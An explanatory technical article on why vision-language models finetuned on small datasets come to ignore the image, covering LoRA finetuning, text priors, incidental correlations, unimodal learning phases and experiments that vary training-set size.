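# Why vision-language models finetuned on little data may ignore the image, and how to detect and prevent it

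## Background: how a vision-language model is finetuned and what ignoring the image means

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and writes text as output. For example, it can take a photograph of a machine part and answer whether a screw is missing. Users with a narrow task can finetune a general-purpose VLM, which means training it further on their own labelled examples. In medicine or industrial inspection, these examples are often few because an expert has to write or check each one. A model finetuned on them can score well even if the image hardly affects its answers, because the wording of the question and the patterns the model had already learned are usually enough to produce the right answer. This problem is hard to notice because the answers read equally well whether or not the model uses the image.

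### The parts of a vision-language model

Most current VLMs join three networks. An image encoder divides the picture into small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. A language model, already trained on a large body of text, takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, each with its own vector) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The connector, a small network between the two, converts the encoder's vectors into vectors the language model can process.

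*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, whose design many later models follow. Its connector was a single matrix W, which turned the encoder's output Z into vectors H = WZ. The language model received these vectors in the same sequence as those of the question. Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba that much finetuning work uses, has a slightly larger connector but also treats the connector's output "like the embedding of any other token" (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026).

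An image takes up a lot of room in that sequence. In Google's Gemma 3, the encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, and averaging over neighbouring patches reduces these to 256 vectors, each covering a square of 56 by 56 pixels (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). A short question may have twenty tokens. But the image's share of the input does not determine its influence on the answer. *When Language Overrules* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier position when it computes the next token. In the last layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average text token received 33 times as much attention as the average image token, although the image tokens together received slightly more than half of the total. Attention is only a rough guide to influence, as Wu and colleagues point out.

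### What training rewards

Write v for the image vectors, x for the question and y for the correct answer, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | v, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gives each token of the correct answer a high probability. Only the answer tokens count. The model does not have to produce the image tokens, so developers leave them out of the sum, as Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, explain for their own model.

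This formula has no term for where the evidence for the answer came from. If the question alone predicts the answer, the loss can fall without any contribution from v. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) added a visual tag that identified the task to every training frame of a robot policy, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The policy never learned to use the tag, because the instruction was already enough to fit the data. A policy can also ignore the instruction. A single policy was trained on scenes where only the instruction identified the task and on scenes where the layout identified it. It carried out the instructed task on 98% of trials in the first kind of scene and on none in the second. Either kind of input may be ignored when it is redundant, and in question answering the redundant input is often the image.

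Developers usually apply this loss in stages. Liu and colleagues first trained only LLaVA's connector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 instructions with answers. The second stage is supervised finetuning, which means further training a pretrained model on example inputs with the desired outputs. Current models are trained on far more data. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team trained the connector on 67 billion tokens and then the whole model on about 2.1 trillion, before supervised finetuning on about 1.2 million samples, a third of which had no image. Someone who adapts a released model to a specialist task adds another round of supervised finetuning.

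That last round often trains only a small number of new weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed the usual method, low-rank adaptation. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, they keep W₀ fixed and add the product of two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k), where the rank r is small. For an input u the layer then computes

h = W₀u + BAu,

with a constant scaling on the second term. With a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers in place of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so at the first step the model behaves exactly as it did before finetuning and keeps every expectation it took from its earlier training.

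Most of the new weights go into the language model. *DS@GT ARC at ImageCLEFmedical 2026* (2026) describes a common setup that freezes the encoder and the connector and adapts only the language model's attention modules. The finetuning in *General Hazard Detection* (2026) adapted all three parts of a model with 7.1 billion weights, but 20 million of the 21.3 million trainable weights were in the language model. Such finetuning mainly changes how the language model gets from its input to an answer and leaves the image vectors almost unchanged.

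### The text prior

The language models underlying Qwen3-VL were pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Specialist finetuning sets are tiny by comparison. *The Illusion of Expertise* (2026) reports finetuning Qwen2.5-VL on food and satellite images with 20,000 samples per domain. If each answer were 100 tokens long, that would be 2 million answer tokens, or one for every 18 million tokens in Qwen3's pretraining. Many sets are much smaller, and training then repeats the same examples many times. *Answer-Conditioned Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Few-Shot Industrial Vision with Small VLMs* (2026) reports 40 passes over the data for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) reports 10 for MedGemma-4B.

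These ratios do not measure influence, because finetuning comes last and concentrates on one task, so a few hundred steps can change a model's answers considerably. The volume of text does explain why the language model favours an answer to most questions before it receives an image. The answer it would favour from the text alone is its text prior. Part of this prior comes from pretraining, where bananas are nearly always yellow. Part can also come from the finetuning set. If nine in ten questions there that begin "Is there a fracture" have the answer "no", the model can learn to answer "no" from those words.

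### Visual neglect

To determine whether the image affects a model's answer, we can compare two probability distributions over possible answers y: p(y | v, x), given the image v and the question x, and p(y | x), given the question alone. If they are the same, the image made no difference. This is not necessarily a fault, since some questions can be answered without the image. Visual neglect means that the model's answers depend on the image less than the task requires. A difference between the distributions does not prove that the model used the image well, because the model may respond to the mere presence of an image. Its answers must also change in the right direction when the content of the image changes.

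Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, made the comparison on pictures that contradict expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on the shoulder instead of the expected parrot. They measured the model's preference for "eagle" over "parrot" with the image, and took its preference for "parrot" over "eagle" without the image as the text prior. A picture counted as a conflict for a model only if the model favoured the expected answer without the image. The table gives the share of conflicts in which the model preferred the answer the image supports when it had the image. This share varies widely across designs.

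| How the image reaches the language model | Models, with share of conflicts won by the image |
|---|---|
| Encoder and connector | LLaVA-1.5-7B (73.4%), LLaVA-NeXT-7B (73.6%), BakLLaVA-7B (74.3%), Qwen2.5-VL-7B (79.8%) |
| Encoder and connector, averaged down to 256 vectors | Gemma-3-12B (80.6%) |
| Encoder and connector, with a mostly convolutional language model | LFM2-VL-3B (77.1%) |
| Encoder, then a module that condenses the image | InstructBLIP-7B (78.7%), Idefics2-8B (81.6%) |
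| Separate cross-attention layers, no image vectors in the sequence | Llama-3.2-11B (74.5%) |
| Raw patches, no encoder | Fuyu-8B (67.5%) |
| Image converted to discrete tokens in the text vocabulary | Emu3-Chat (64.1%) |

The models followed the text prior instead of the image between 18% and 36% of the time. These were general-purpose models that had not been finetuned further on a small specialist dataset. The prior and the image mostly agree on ordinary pictures, so the rate of wrong answers would be lower on those. The table is also a poor basis for ranking designs, because the models differ in their language models and training data as well.

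### Three explanations for the same behaviour

A finetuned model may give the same answers with and without the image because the questions don't require it. In that case, the model has learned what it was trained to do, and the dataset or the test needs fixing. This is easy to confuse with a model neglecting an image it needs. In the survey *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?*, Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in which switching off the neurons specific to medical or driving images barely lowered a model's scores. They conclude that those tasks do not require the image, but a model that neglected images it needed would have shown the same small drop.

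Alternatively, the detail may never have reached the language model in usable form. A hairline crack can vanish when the software shrinks a photograph to the encoder's input size, or when 56 by 56 pixels become one vector. Vankadaru and DuTell found that halving the size of the decisive object reduced the preference for the image's answer by 0.60 to 1.08 logits on the four models they tested (a logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability). Further training of the language model cannot recover detail that the encoder has lost.

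In visual suppression, by contrast, the information is present inside the language model but does not determine the answer. In several studies that Vankadaru and DuTell cite, researchers could still read the image's content from a model's internal activations when the model answered from its prior. Vankadaru and DuTell also amplified a small set of components that carry the image's evidence to the answer, without changing the image itself. This reversed 12 to 33% of the decisions that had followed the prior instead of the image, so the evidence was present in at least those cases. The remaining two thirds or more could be cases of poor encoding, or of suppression that this intervention was too crude to undo.

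### The early history, and the names

The problem is older than today's models. Around 2016, systems for visual question answering (VQA) combined an image network with a question network and picked one of a few thousand frequent answers. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016) examined 263 questions that each occurred with at least 25 images. For 56% of these questions, one standard model gave the same answer for at least half the images. Its accuracy on such questions was slightly above its average, so repeating an answer worked. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh called this behaviour in a sense "correct", since models are trained to capture the statistics of the dataset.

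*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) showed how strong those statistics were. In the main VQA dataset, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. A text-only baseline, which received the questions without the images, reached 48.2% overall, against 60.4% for the best system with images. To balance the data, annotators looked for a second, similar image that gave each question a different answer. The best system fell to 54.2% on the balanced test and rose to 56.1% after training on a balanced set of the original size. Some of the drop was unavoidable, because balancing made lucky guesses rarer for every model.

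*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) made the test harder by rearranging the same data so that the common answers to each type of question differed between training and test. The accuracy of the system that had led in 2016 dropped from 59.7% to 36.3%. These systems had no large pretrained language model to write the answer, so most of their text prior came from the dataset. A VLM finetuned today gets a text prior from both the dataset and its pretraining. The problem persists in recent models. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tested eleven VLMs, and every one did worse when the questions came directly from the image and their wording therefore revealed less about the answer.

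Researchers have given this phenomenon many names. Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2024), in *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, list unimodal bias, greedy learning, modality competition, modality laziness and modality underutilization, where a modality is a kind of input such as image or text. Sim and colleagues use the term modality collapse, Wu and colleagues use text dominance, and Vankadaru and DuTell use prior override. These terms overlap but are not interchangeable. Zhang and colleagues use unimodal bias to mean that a network learns from one input earlier than from another, passing through a unimodal phase in between. Text dominance refers to attention, and prior override refers to cases where the image contradicts what the model expects.

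### What counts as scarce data

A training set can have too few examples, too few distinct images, or too little variety in the answers to the same question, and it can have one of these shortages without the others. The industrial study with Qwen2.5-VL-3B made four training pairs from each labelled image, which quadrupled the number of examples without adding any images. The original VQA dataset had 614,000 questions about 204,000 images, but the answers to many kinds of question varied little. A set of fifty photographs, all paired with the same question and with the answers evenly divided, is very small, but the question's wording doesn't help a model predict the answer.

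The variety of answers to a question limits how much the image can lower the loss. A predictor that has only the question can at best reach an average loss of H(A | Q), the entropy (remaining uncertainty) of the answer given the question. With the image as well, the best possible loss is H(A | Q, V). The difference is the most that training can gain from the image, and it can never exceed H(A | Q). Goyal and colleagues found that 98% of the questions beginning "Is there a clock" had the answer "yes". Treated as a choice between yes and no, that leaves 0.14 bits of uncertainty for the image to remove, compared with 1 bit for an even split. For the same reason, they argued that answers must be balanced for each question, not just across the whole dataset. In a small dataset, this balance can fail because a few examples with the same wording happen to share an answer, which is an incidental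 correlation.

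## Why a small training set favours the text

In a small dataset, some feature of the text will often predict the answers by chance. *Detecting Incidental Correlation in Multimodal Learning via Latent Variable Modeling* (Makino, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "incidental correlation" for a correlation that appears in a small sample but is absent from the process that generates the data. Earlier researchers had attributed a network's neglect of one input to systematic bias in how people built datasets, or to network designs and training methods that could not learn how two inputs interact. Makino and colleagues argue that having too few examples can cause this neglect even without either fault.

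Accidental matches between the text and the answers are only part of the explanation, since image features can match the answers by accident too. Whether a network relies on the text also depends on which input it learns from first and how much error remains afterwards.

### How chance creates a shortcut

The argument starts from an idealised account of where data come from. A hidden variable z influences both inputs, and the inputs alone determine the answer. Suppose z is the production line that made a machine part, and each line has its own inspector. The line affects how the part looks in the photograph and how the inspector words the question. But whether a screw is missing depends only on the part. Once we have the image v and the question x, knowing the line adds nothing to our estimate of the answer y:

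p(y | v, x, z) = p(y | v, x).

A model that receives only the question does not have this protection. The wording reveals the line, and the line is a clue to what the part looks like, so the wording is a weak clue to the answer. That clue fails when an inspector moves to another line. In an earlier workshop paper, *Mitigating input-causing confounding in multimodal learning via the backdoor adjustment*, Makino, Geras and Cho give this as the reason a model with all the inputs should be more robust than a model with one.

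Now suppose the factory has only ten labelled photographs, and the five that show a missing screw all happen to come from line 2. The equation above no longer describes the sample, because the line appears to affect the answer directly. A network can therefore fit the ten examples by recognising the wording of line 2's inspector. According to Makino and colleagues, small datasets drawn from the idealised process are more probable under an alternative process, with spurious paths between inputs and answer, than under the one that produced them. A network that fits such a sample well will tend to learn the spurious paths.

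To measure the severity of the problem, they fit a variational autoencoder to the dataset. This is a network that explains each example by means of a hidden variable. It has a prior distribution over that variable and computes a posterior distribution, which is its revised estimate after it has processed the example. The authors set up their version so that the posterior encodes the spurious correlation between the inputs and the answer. If there is no such correlation, the posterior has nothing to encode and can stay where the prior is. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the posterior q moves from the prior p:

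D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) log [q(z) / p(z)],

where the sum runs over the values of z and becomes an integral if z is continuous. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, it is 0.5 if their means are 1 apart and 2 if they are 2 apart.

An ordinary variational autoencoder can often explain the same data equally well with quite different hidden variables, so the divergence can depend on which of them training happens to find. Makino and colleagues therefore use an identifiable version, whose hidden variable is determined by the data, and report a comparison showing that identifiability matters. They recommend the method for deciding whether to collect more data. Since no natural cut-off marks a dataset as too small, the divergence is probably easier to interpret as a trend, computed on a quarter of the examples, then half, then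 all of them.

Their experiments used synthetic data, VQA v2.0 (the balanced dataset of Goyal and colleagues) and NLVR2, in which a model decides whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. When data were scarce, incidental correlation emerged and led networks to underuse an input. The synthetic data matter because the experimenters know the process that generated them, so they can rule out an unnoticed systematic bias.

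NLVR2 is demanding for a different reason. Its makers tried to rule out language bias by having annotators write sentences that were true of some images in a similar-looking set and false of others, as Madaan, Makino and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jointly Modeling Inter- & Intra-Modality Dependencies for Multi-modal Learning*. The same sentence therefore occurs with conflicting labels, so a model cannot get the answer from the sentence alone.

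A random subsample can undo this balance. Suppose a dataset has 5,000 sentences, each with two image pairs for which it is true and two for which it is false, making 20,000 examples. If 500 examples are drawn at random, about 93% of them will have a sentence that occurs only once in the sample. For these, the sentence alone identifies the label, so a network that can memorise a few hundred sentences can learn the labels without using the images. Drawing 125 sentences with all four of their examples would give a sample of the same size and preserve the balance.

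The previous section's limit on how much the image can lower the average loss, H(A | Q), also applies within the training sample. If every question in the sample is worded differently, each appears with only one answer, so the sample's H(A | Q) is zero, however uncertain the answers are in general. In principle, the text alone can then bring the training loss to zero.

### How many accidental matches to expect

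As an illustration not taken from any study, suppose the text has 10,000 yes/no features, such as whether the question contains the word "visible" or has more than eight words. Assume that each feature is a fair coin toss, independent of the others and of the answer, and that half of the training examples have the answer "yes" and half "no". With n training examples, a given feature matches all the answers with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the number of matches follows a binomial distribution.

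| Training examples | Features expected to match every answer | Features expected to match at least 65% | Typical best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | about 1,700 | 10 of 10 |
| 20 | 0.01 | about 1,300 | 18 of 20 |
| 100 | practically none | about 18 | 69 of 100 |
| 1,000 | practically none | practically none | 56% |

With ten examples, about ten useless features predict every answer correctly by chance. If one feature of the image is the real cause, the training loss doesn't distinguish it from those ten. With twenty examples, there is only about a 1% chance that any useless feature matches every answer, but training can still begin by relying on one that is right 18 times out of 20. With a thousand examples, the best accidental feature is barely better than guessing.

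The assumptions err in both directions. Features of real questions overlap heavily, so 10,000 independent features may be too many for a text of twenty words. But the calculation assumes the model uses only one feature at a time, while a network combines them. A linear rule with as many independent features as there are examples can fit any set of answers exactly, including random ones. The table therefore understates how large a dataset can get before a flexible model can no longer fit coincidences. It also counts a feature only if its "yes" matches the answer "yes". A feature that is always wrong is just as useful to a network as one that is always right, and including such features would double the counts in the first two columns.

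More examples remove accidental matches but not systematic bias. If nearly all questions that begin "Is there a clock" have the answer "yes" because of how annotators choose their questions, ten times as much data from the same annotators will be just as lopsided. It is therefore worth finding out which problem a dataset has before paying for more labels.

### Why the text tends to win

Photographs also contain many accidental features. The lighting, the colour of the workbench or a scratch on the lens can match ten answers as easily as a word can, and an image has more of these features than a short question. A model that relies on the colour of the workbench has learned the wrong thing, but it still uses the image. Incidental correlation therefore explains why a model would rely on an accidental feature, but not why that feature would be in the text.

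A VLM finetuned on little data may favour the text for two plausible reasons. First, its language model already distinguishes fine differences in wording, because predicting text requires this, so learning a rule based on wording may take only a small change in the weights. Second, common LoRA set-ups place most or all of the trainable weights in the language model, so learning a new visual distinction that the encoder does not represent clearly, such as whether a surface has a hairline crack, may require changes to frozen parts of the network.

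Once the text predicts the answers, the training loss itself slows down further learning from the image. The network computes a score sₖ for every possible answer k and turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

The loss on one example is −log p for the correct answer, the cross-entropy. Differentiating it with respect to a score gives

∂L/∂sₖ = pₖ − tₖ,

where the target tₖ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other. The error signal at the output is the prediction minus the target. A weight w anywhere in the network, including those that process the image, receives this signal multiplied by the weight's own effect on the scores:

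∂L/∂w = Σₖ (pₖ − tₖ) ∂sₖ/∂w.

When a network is undecided between two possible answers, the error in its predicted probability is 0.5. When the text alone is enough for it to give the correct answer a probability of 99%, the error is 0.01. A weight on the visual route that has the same effect on the scores in both cases gets one fiftieth of the gradient in the second.

The examples that a text shortcut gets wrong still produce a strong training signal. Suppose the shortcut answers 95 of 100 examples correctly and five incorrectly, each time with 99% confidence. The 95 contribute a total error of 0.95 and the five contribute 4.95, so the five supply 84% of the remaining signal. This should push the network towards using the image, but with so few exceptions it can instead memorise the wording of the five questions. A dataset of 10,000 with the same proportions would have 500 exceptions, and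 a rule that uses the image may well be easier to learn than 500 separate exceptions. No experiment described here tests this explanation directly, but it suggests why a shortcut that is equally reliable in both datasets could do more harm in the small one.

Long answers also dilute the training signal from the image. During training, a VLM predicts each token from the correct tokens before it. If the answer is "There is a fracture of the left wrist", the model may need the image to predict "a" (rather than "no") and "left". It can predict most of the other tokens from the question and the preceding tokens, so the loss on them is low from the start or falls as the model learns the usual phrasing.

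Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so if all the gradients for a weight shrink fiftyfold, its steps may eventually be about as large as before. But when little consistent error is left, these steps can follow the noise of individual examples more than any useful direction. Many training schedules also reduce the learning rate over time, so a signal that reaches the visual weights late has less effect.

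### The unimodal phase

The argument so far assumes that the network learns from the text first. For deep linear networks, Zhang and colleagues worked out what determines which input the network learns from first and how much later it learns from the other. These networks have several layers but lack the nonlinear functions that ordinary networks have between layers. They can represent only a linear relation between input and output, but the way they learn over time is still complicated enough to be informative, and it can be solved mathematically.

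The result depends on where the network combines the two inputs. In a network with early fusion, the first layer combines them and they share all the later layers. In a network with late fusion, each input has its own branch of layers, and the network adds the branches' outputs at the end. With early fusion, the network learns from both inputs at about the same time, because the weights that grow in the shared layers for one input also serve the other. With late fusion, it goes through a unimodal phase, in which it has learned from one input and hardly at all from the other. The later the layer that combines the inputs, the longer this phase lasts.

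For a late-fusion network with two layers, the theory yields a formula. Take two inputs, xA and xB, each a single number with mean zero, and call their covariances with the answer cA and cB, with cA the larger. The covariance measures how strongly an input and the answer vary together, and it grows with the scale of the input. After the network has learned to predict the answer from xA alone, some error remains, and c′ is the covariance of xB with that remaining error:

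c′ = cB − cA · cov(xA, xB) / var(xA).

If tA and tB are the times at which the network learns each input, then

tB / tA = 1 + (cA − cB) / c′.

When the inputs are vectors, the lengths of the covariance vectors replace the single numbers.

Each branch multiplies its input by two weights, one per layer, and both start at a small value u. Near zero, each weight grows in proportion to the other, so the pair grows exponentially, at a rate cA in one branch and cB in the other. In suitable units of time, branch A reaches its full size at tA = ln(1/u) / cA. By then, branch B has covered only a fraction cB/cA of the distance from u to its full size, measured on a logarithmic scale. It covers the rest at the rate c′, because only the error that xA leaves unexplained now drives its growth. Adding branch B's time before and after tA, then dividing by tA, gives the formula.

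For example, suppose y = xA + xB, where xA has a standard deviation of 2 and xB has a standard deviation of 1. If the inputs are uncorrelated, cA = 4, cB = 1 and c′ = 1, so the ratio is 1 + 3/1 = 4. The network takes four times as long to learn from xB as from xA, although both have the same weight in the true rule. If the correlation is 0.5, the covariance between the inputs is 1, so cA = 5, cB = 2 and c′ = 2 − 5/4 = 0.75. The ratio rises to 1 + 3/0.75 = 5. At a correlation of 0.9, it is about 17.

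During the unimodal phase of the correlated case, the network also gives xA too much weight. The best prediction from xA alone multiplies it by 5/4, although its true weight is 1, because xA correlates with xB and so predicts part of xB's contribution. A vision-language model could likewise give too much weight to a question's wording when it correlates with what the photograph shows.

The input a network learns first is not always the more informative one. Suppose y = xA + 4xB, where the inputs are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 3 and 1. Their covariances with y are cA = 9 and cB = 4, so the network learns xA first, even though xA accounts for only 9/25 of the variation in y and xB accounts for 16/25. A network that stops training in the unimodal phase has therefore learned to use only the less informative input, because that input has the larger scale.

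The amount of data determines whether the unimodal phase does lasting damage. Zhang and colleagues simulated late-fusion training with 700 samples and with 70. With 700, the network passed through the unimodal phase and then learned the second input, so the bias was temporary. The network trained on 70 samples had more adjustable weights than examples, and it began to overfit the first input while still in the unimodal phase. Its error on new data reached its minimum and began to rise before it had learned the second input.

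Early stopping, a common precaution against overfitting, keeps the version of the network that does best on held-out data. In the 70-sample case, this selects a version from the unimodal phase, so the bias becomes permanent. With more training, the network would have learned to use the second input, but it would also have fitted more noise. Someone who finetunes on a few dozen examples is likely to use early stopping because they are worried about overfitting.

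Under the formula, the delay can even be infinite. On a finite sample, c′ is the covariance between xB and the error left on the training examples. If xA has at least as many independent dimensions as there are examples, a linear rule can fit every answer exactly from xA alone. No error is then left to train the weights on xB, so c′ is zero and the delay is infinite. The same thing happens in the calculation with 10,000 text features, where a combination of accidental matches reproduces all the answers and leaves no error for the image to reduce.

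The predictions were tested on networks with ReLU, a standard nonlinear function, and on a noisy version of the MNIST images of handwritten digits. These tests showed that the results extend to nonlinear networks in certain settings. All of the theory assumes that training starts from small random weights.

### Greedy learning and competition between inputs

Networks trained for practical tasks show a similar imbalance between inputs. *What Makes Training Multi-Modal Classification Networks Hard* (2020) found that in video classification, the best network with a single input often beat a network trained on all the inputs. The paper attributed this to two causes. The multi-input network is larger and so overfits more easily, and different inputs overfit and generalise at different rates, so no single training schedule suits them all.

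Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, proposed that training is greedy, meaning that a network comes to rely on the input it can learn from fastest and does not go on to learn from the others. They used networks with two branches that exchange information at several layers. To measure how much a branch gains from the other input, they replaced the incoming information with its average over the training set and recorded the relative drop in accuracy, which they call the conditional utilization rate. In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour and depth video, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without the depth information, while the depth branch lost 1% without the colour information.

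A 1% drop could mean that the colour video was redundant, as when a question can be answered without its image. There is stronger evidence that the network had missed something: guiding training towards the underused input improved accuracy on new data in three datasets, including the gestures. Under greedy learning, the imbalance may also last longer than the linear theory predicts. Zhang and colleagues expect the unimodal phase to end by itself with enough data, but Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues still found the imbalance after training their networks until they classified every training example correctly. The two findings are compatible if, once the networks make no mistakes on the training examples, too little error is left to train the second branch.

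*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proves a related effect for a late-fusion network with one nonlinear layer per input, trained with cross-entropy. In the data it considers, either input is usually enough to identify the class, but each input has rare examples in which its evidence is too weak. The paper proves that a network trained on one input alone learns that input's features well, while joint training leaves some inputs insufficiently learned. Which input the network learns well in joint training depends on how closely the random starting weights of each branch happen to match its input's features.

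Their nonlinear function shows how a small head start can decide the outcome. For small inputs, the function's slope grows as the input raised to the power q − 1, where q is at least 3. With q = 3, a neuron whose starting weights give twice the response has four times the slope, so it learns faster and its lead grows. Both branches receive the same error signal, so once the leading branch has removed most of it, the other has little left to learn from.

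When the text is enough to answer most examples, the rare ones on which it fails could teach the model to use the image. A small training set is more likely to contain none of them. If the text fails on 2% of cases, a random training set of 50 examples has a 36% chance of including no such case. With 500 examples, the chance is about 1 in 24,000. The model can fit a set without these cases using the text alone, and a held-out set of the same size may not contain any either.

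Huang and colleagues also trained classifiers on product images and text. For some classes, such as "fabric" and "business", image features from the jointly trained network gave zero accuracy, although a network trained only on images had learned something about those classes. The input that a network fails to learn from can therefore differ between classes, and an average over all classes can hide this failure.

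Joint training does not always have this effect. Madaan and colleagues compared networks trained jointly on both inputs with combinations of networks trained separately on each. The joint network was more accurate on images and sounds of digits (71.7% against 68.6%), but the separately trained networks did better on knee MRI scans, where the two parts of the raw signal were the separate inputs. They attribute the difference to how the inputs relate to the label. Joint training is better when the answer depends on the combination of inputs, and separate training is better when each input carries its own evidence. The answer to a question like "Is the screw on the left missing?" depends on the combination, because neither the photograph nor the question is enough by itself.

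### What carries over to a pretrained model

All these networks learned to use their inputs during the training under study. A pretrained VLM, however, can already use the image to answer, and has a strong text prior, before finetuning begins. Huang and colleagues explicitly exclude work with pretrained encoders from the scope of their theory.

The chance matches between text and answers also occur when finetuning a pretrained model, because they depend on the sample, not the network. It is less certain that a pretrained model exploits them, since it does not treat 10,000 text features alike. It may be slow to learn a meaningless rule, such as "questions of more than eight words have the answer yes", and quick to learn one that fits what it learned in pretraining. If so, it would be less vulnerable to arbitrary matches than the calculation implies, and more vulnerable to plausible ones. This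 is a conjecture, although LoRA does leave enough adjustable weights to memorise a small dataset.

The formula for the error signal holds exactly for any network trained with cross-entropy, but the starting weights affect how strong the signal is at first. When the text prior already gives the correct answer a high probability, the signal is weak from the first step, without any unimodal phase. The signal is just as weak when the model already gets the answer from the image, but this does no harm, because finetuning on a familiar kind of picture only needs to preserve what the model can already do. If the task depends on a visual detail that the model has never had to use, such as a particular kind of weld defect, the model has to learn to use it, and a weak signal is a bigger problem.

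The theory's numerical ratio of learning times does not apply to a pretrained VLM. The ratio comes from weights growing exponentially from near zero, and a pretrained VLM has no such weights in either route. LoRA also lacks the slow initial growth that separates the two inputs in the theory. Its correction BAu is a two-layer linear network whose output starts at zero, but only because B starts at zero. A starts at random values of ordinary size, so B can begin to change at once.

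It is also unclear whether a VLM uses early or late fusion. The image first passes through its own encoder, as in late fusion, but the image vectors then share every layer of the language model with the text, as in early fusion. If the encoder and the connector stay frozen, the part that learns is closer to early fusion, for which Zhang and colleagues predict no unimodal phase. So if such a model still learns from the text first, the cause is more likely the model's prior, or the ease of learning from wording, than the mechanism in the linear theory.

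In Huang and colleagues' theorem on competition between inputs, a small random advantage determines which input the model comes to rely on. The text prior of a pretrained large language model looks like a far greater advantage, but the analogy is unproven because the visual route has also been pretrained. Still, pretraining on both inputs does not entirely remove the imbalance. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues cite two studies from 2020 that found unequal use of the inputs in pretrained multimodal models, although those models were much smaller than today's VLMs.

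A weaker version of the warning about early stopping still holds. Held-out data reveal shortcuts that arise by chance in the training set, since the same coincidences usually don't recur there, but not systematic text shortcuts that both sets share. And if the model improves more slowly at using the image than at using the text, the checkpoint with the best held-out score can still hardly use the image.

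The explanations predict different results for a finetuned VLM, so experiments can distinguish them. If incidental correlations cause the model to ignore the image, a text-only baseline trained on the same examples should do well on them and poorly on new ones, and the model should ignore the image less as the dataset grows. If the cause is a systematic shortcut, the baseline should also do well on new examples from the same source, and the problem should persist however large the dataset becomes. If the model is in a unimodal phase, it should use the image more with further training on the same data.

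## What happens when the amount of training data is varied

In the experiment that comes closest to testing whether models depend on text less as the training set grows, a text shortcut was already strong with 1,000 examples and grew stronger as the set approached 57,000. If chance matches between text and answers were the main cause of visual neglect, the shortcut should have weakened. Other experiments vary different quantities, such as the number of image-text pairs in pretraining or the amount of text a model trains on before its first image. Their results indicate that the content of the examples, and when images enter training, can matter as much as the number of examples.

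### A larger finetuning set can strengthen the shortcut

In *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) finetuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on multiple-choice questions about short videos of people handling objects. The options named the same objects but differed in what happened to them, such as whether something moved left or right. To remove questions that the model could already answer from the text alone, the researchers asked each one three times without the video, shuffling the options, and dropped it if the model was right every time. This left 56,922 training questions and 8,016 test questions. Without the video, the original model scored 19.3% on the test questions, below the 25.7% expected from guessing.

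After LoRA finetuning on the full set, the text-only score was 49.8%, and it was already far above chance after the first pass over the data. Finetuning on only 1,000 questions also raised it far above chance, and larger training sets raised it further. Six other models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also gained at least 20 points without the video after finetuning on the full set. Shin and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is a pattern in the whole dataset that any sample contains, not noise from a small sample.

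The design of the questions explains part of this regularity. The actions came in 16 groups, but eight of these had only two members, so the researchers added two fillers to reach four options. The fillers were never the right answer. A model that ruled them out and otherwise guessed would score about 36%, based on the number of test questions in each group. Some actions are also more common than their alternatives, which could account for some of the rest. Such patterns are easier to learn from more examples, as expected of a systematic shortcut.

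The finetuned model also learned to use the video. Its score with the video rose from 49.1% to 89.6%, and the video's benefit grew from 30 to 40 points. But on Perception Test, a benchmark with different videos and questions, accuracy with the video stayed at 61.1%, while text-only accuracy rose from 21.3% to 38.3%. Part of that rise is an artefact of the filter, which removed the questions that the original model got right without the video, so a model that merely guesses differently will score higher. On five other benchmarks, accuracy with the video changed by between −1.5 and +11.8 points.

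These results don't rule out that scarce data also does harm. A text-only score on new questions can only detect shortcuts that work on those questions. Incidental correlations don't carry over to new questions, so a model that had learned one would not score higher on this test, however little it used the video. The previous section's calculation also suggests that chance matches should already be rare with 1,000 examples, the smallest set in the experiment.

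A direct test would be to finetune one VLM on training sets of increasing size, each containing all the smaller ones, starting from a few dozen examples, and measure at each size how much the answers depend on the image. No published study appears to have done this for questions about still images. Such a study would also have to separate the effect of the number of examples from that of the number of training steps, because ten passes over 57,000 examples involve 57 times as many updates as ten passes over 1,000.

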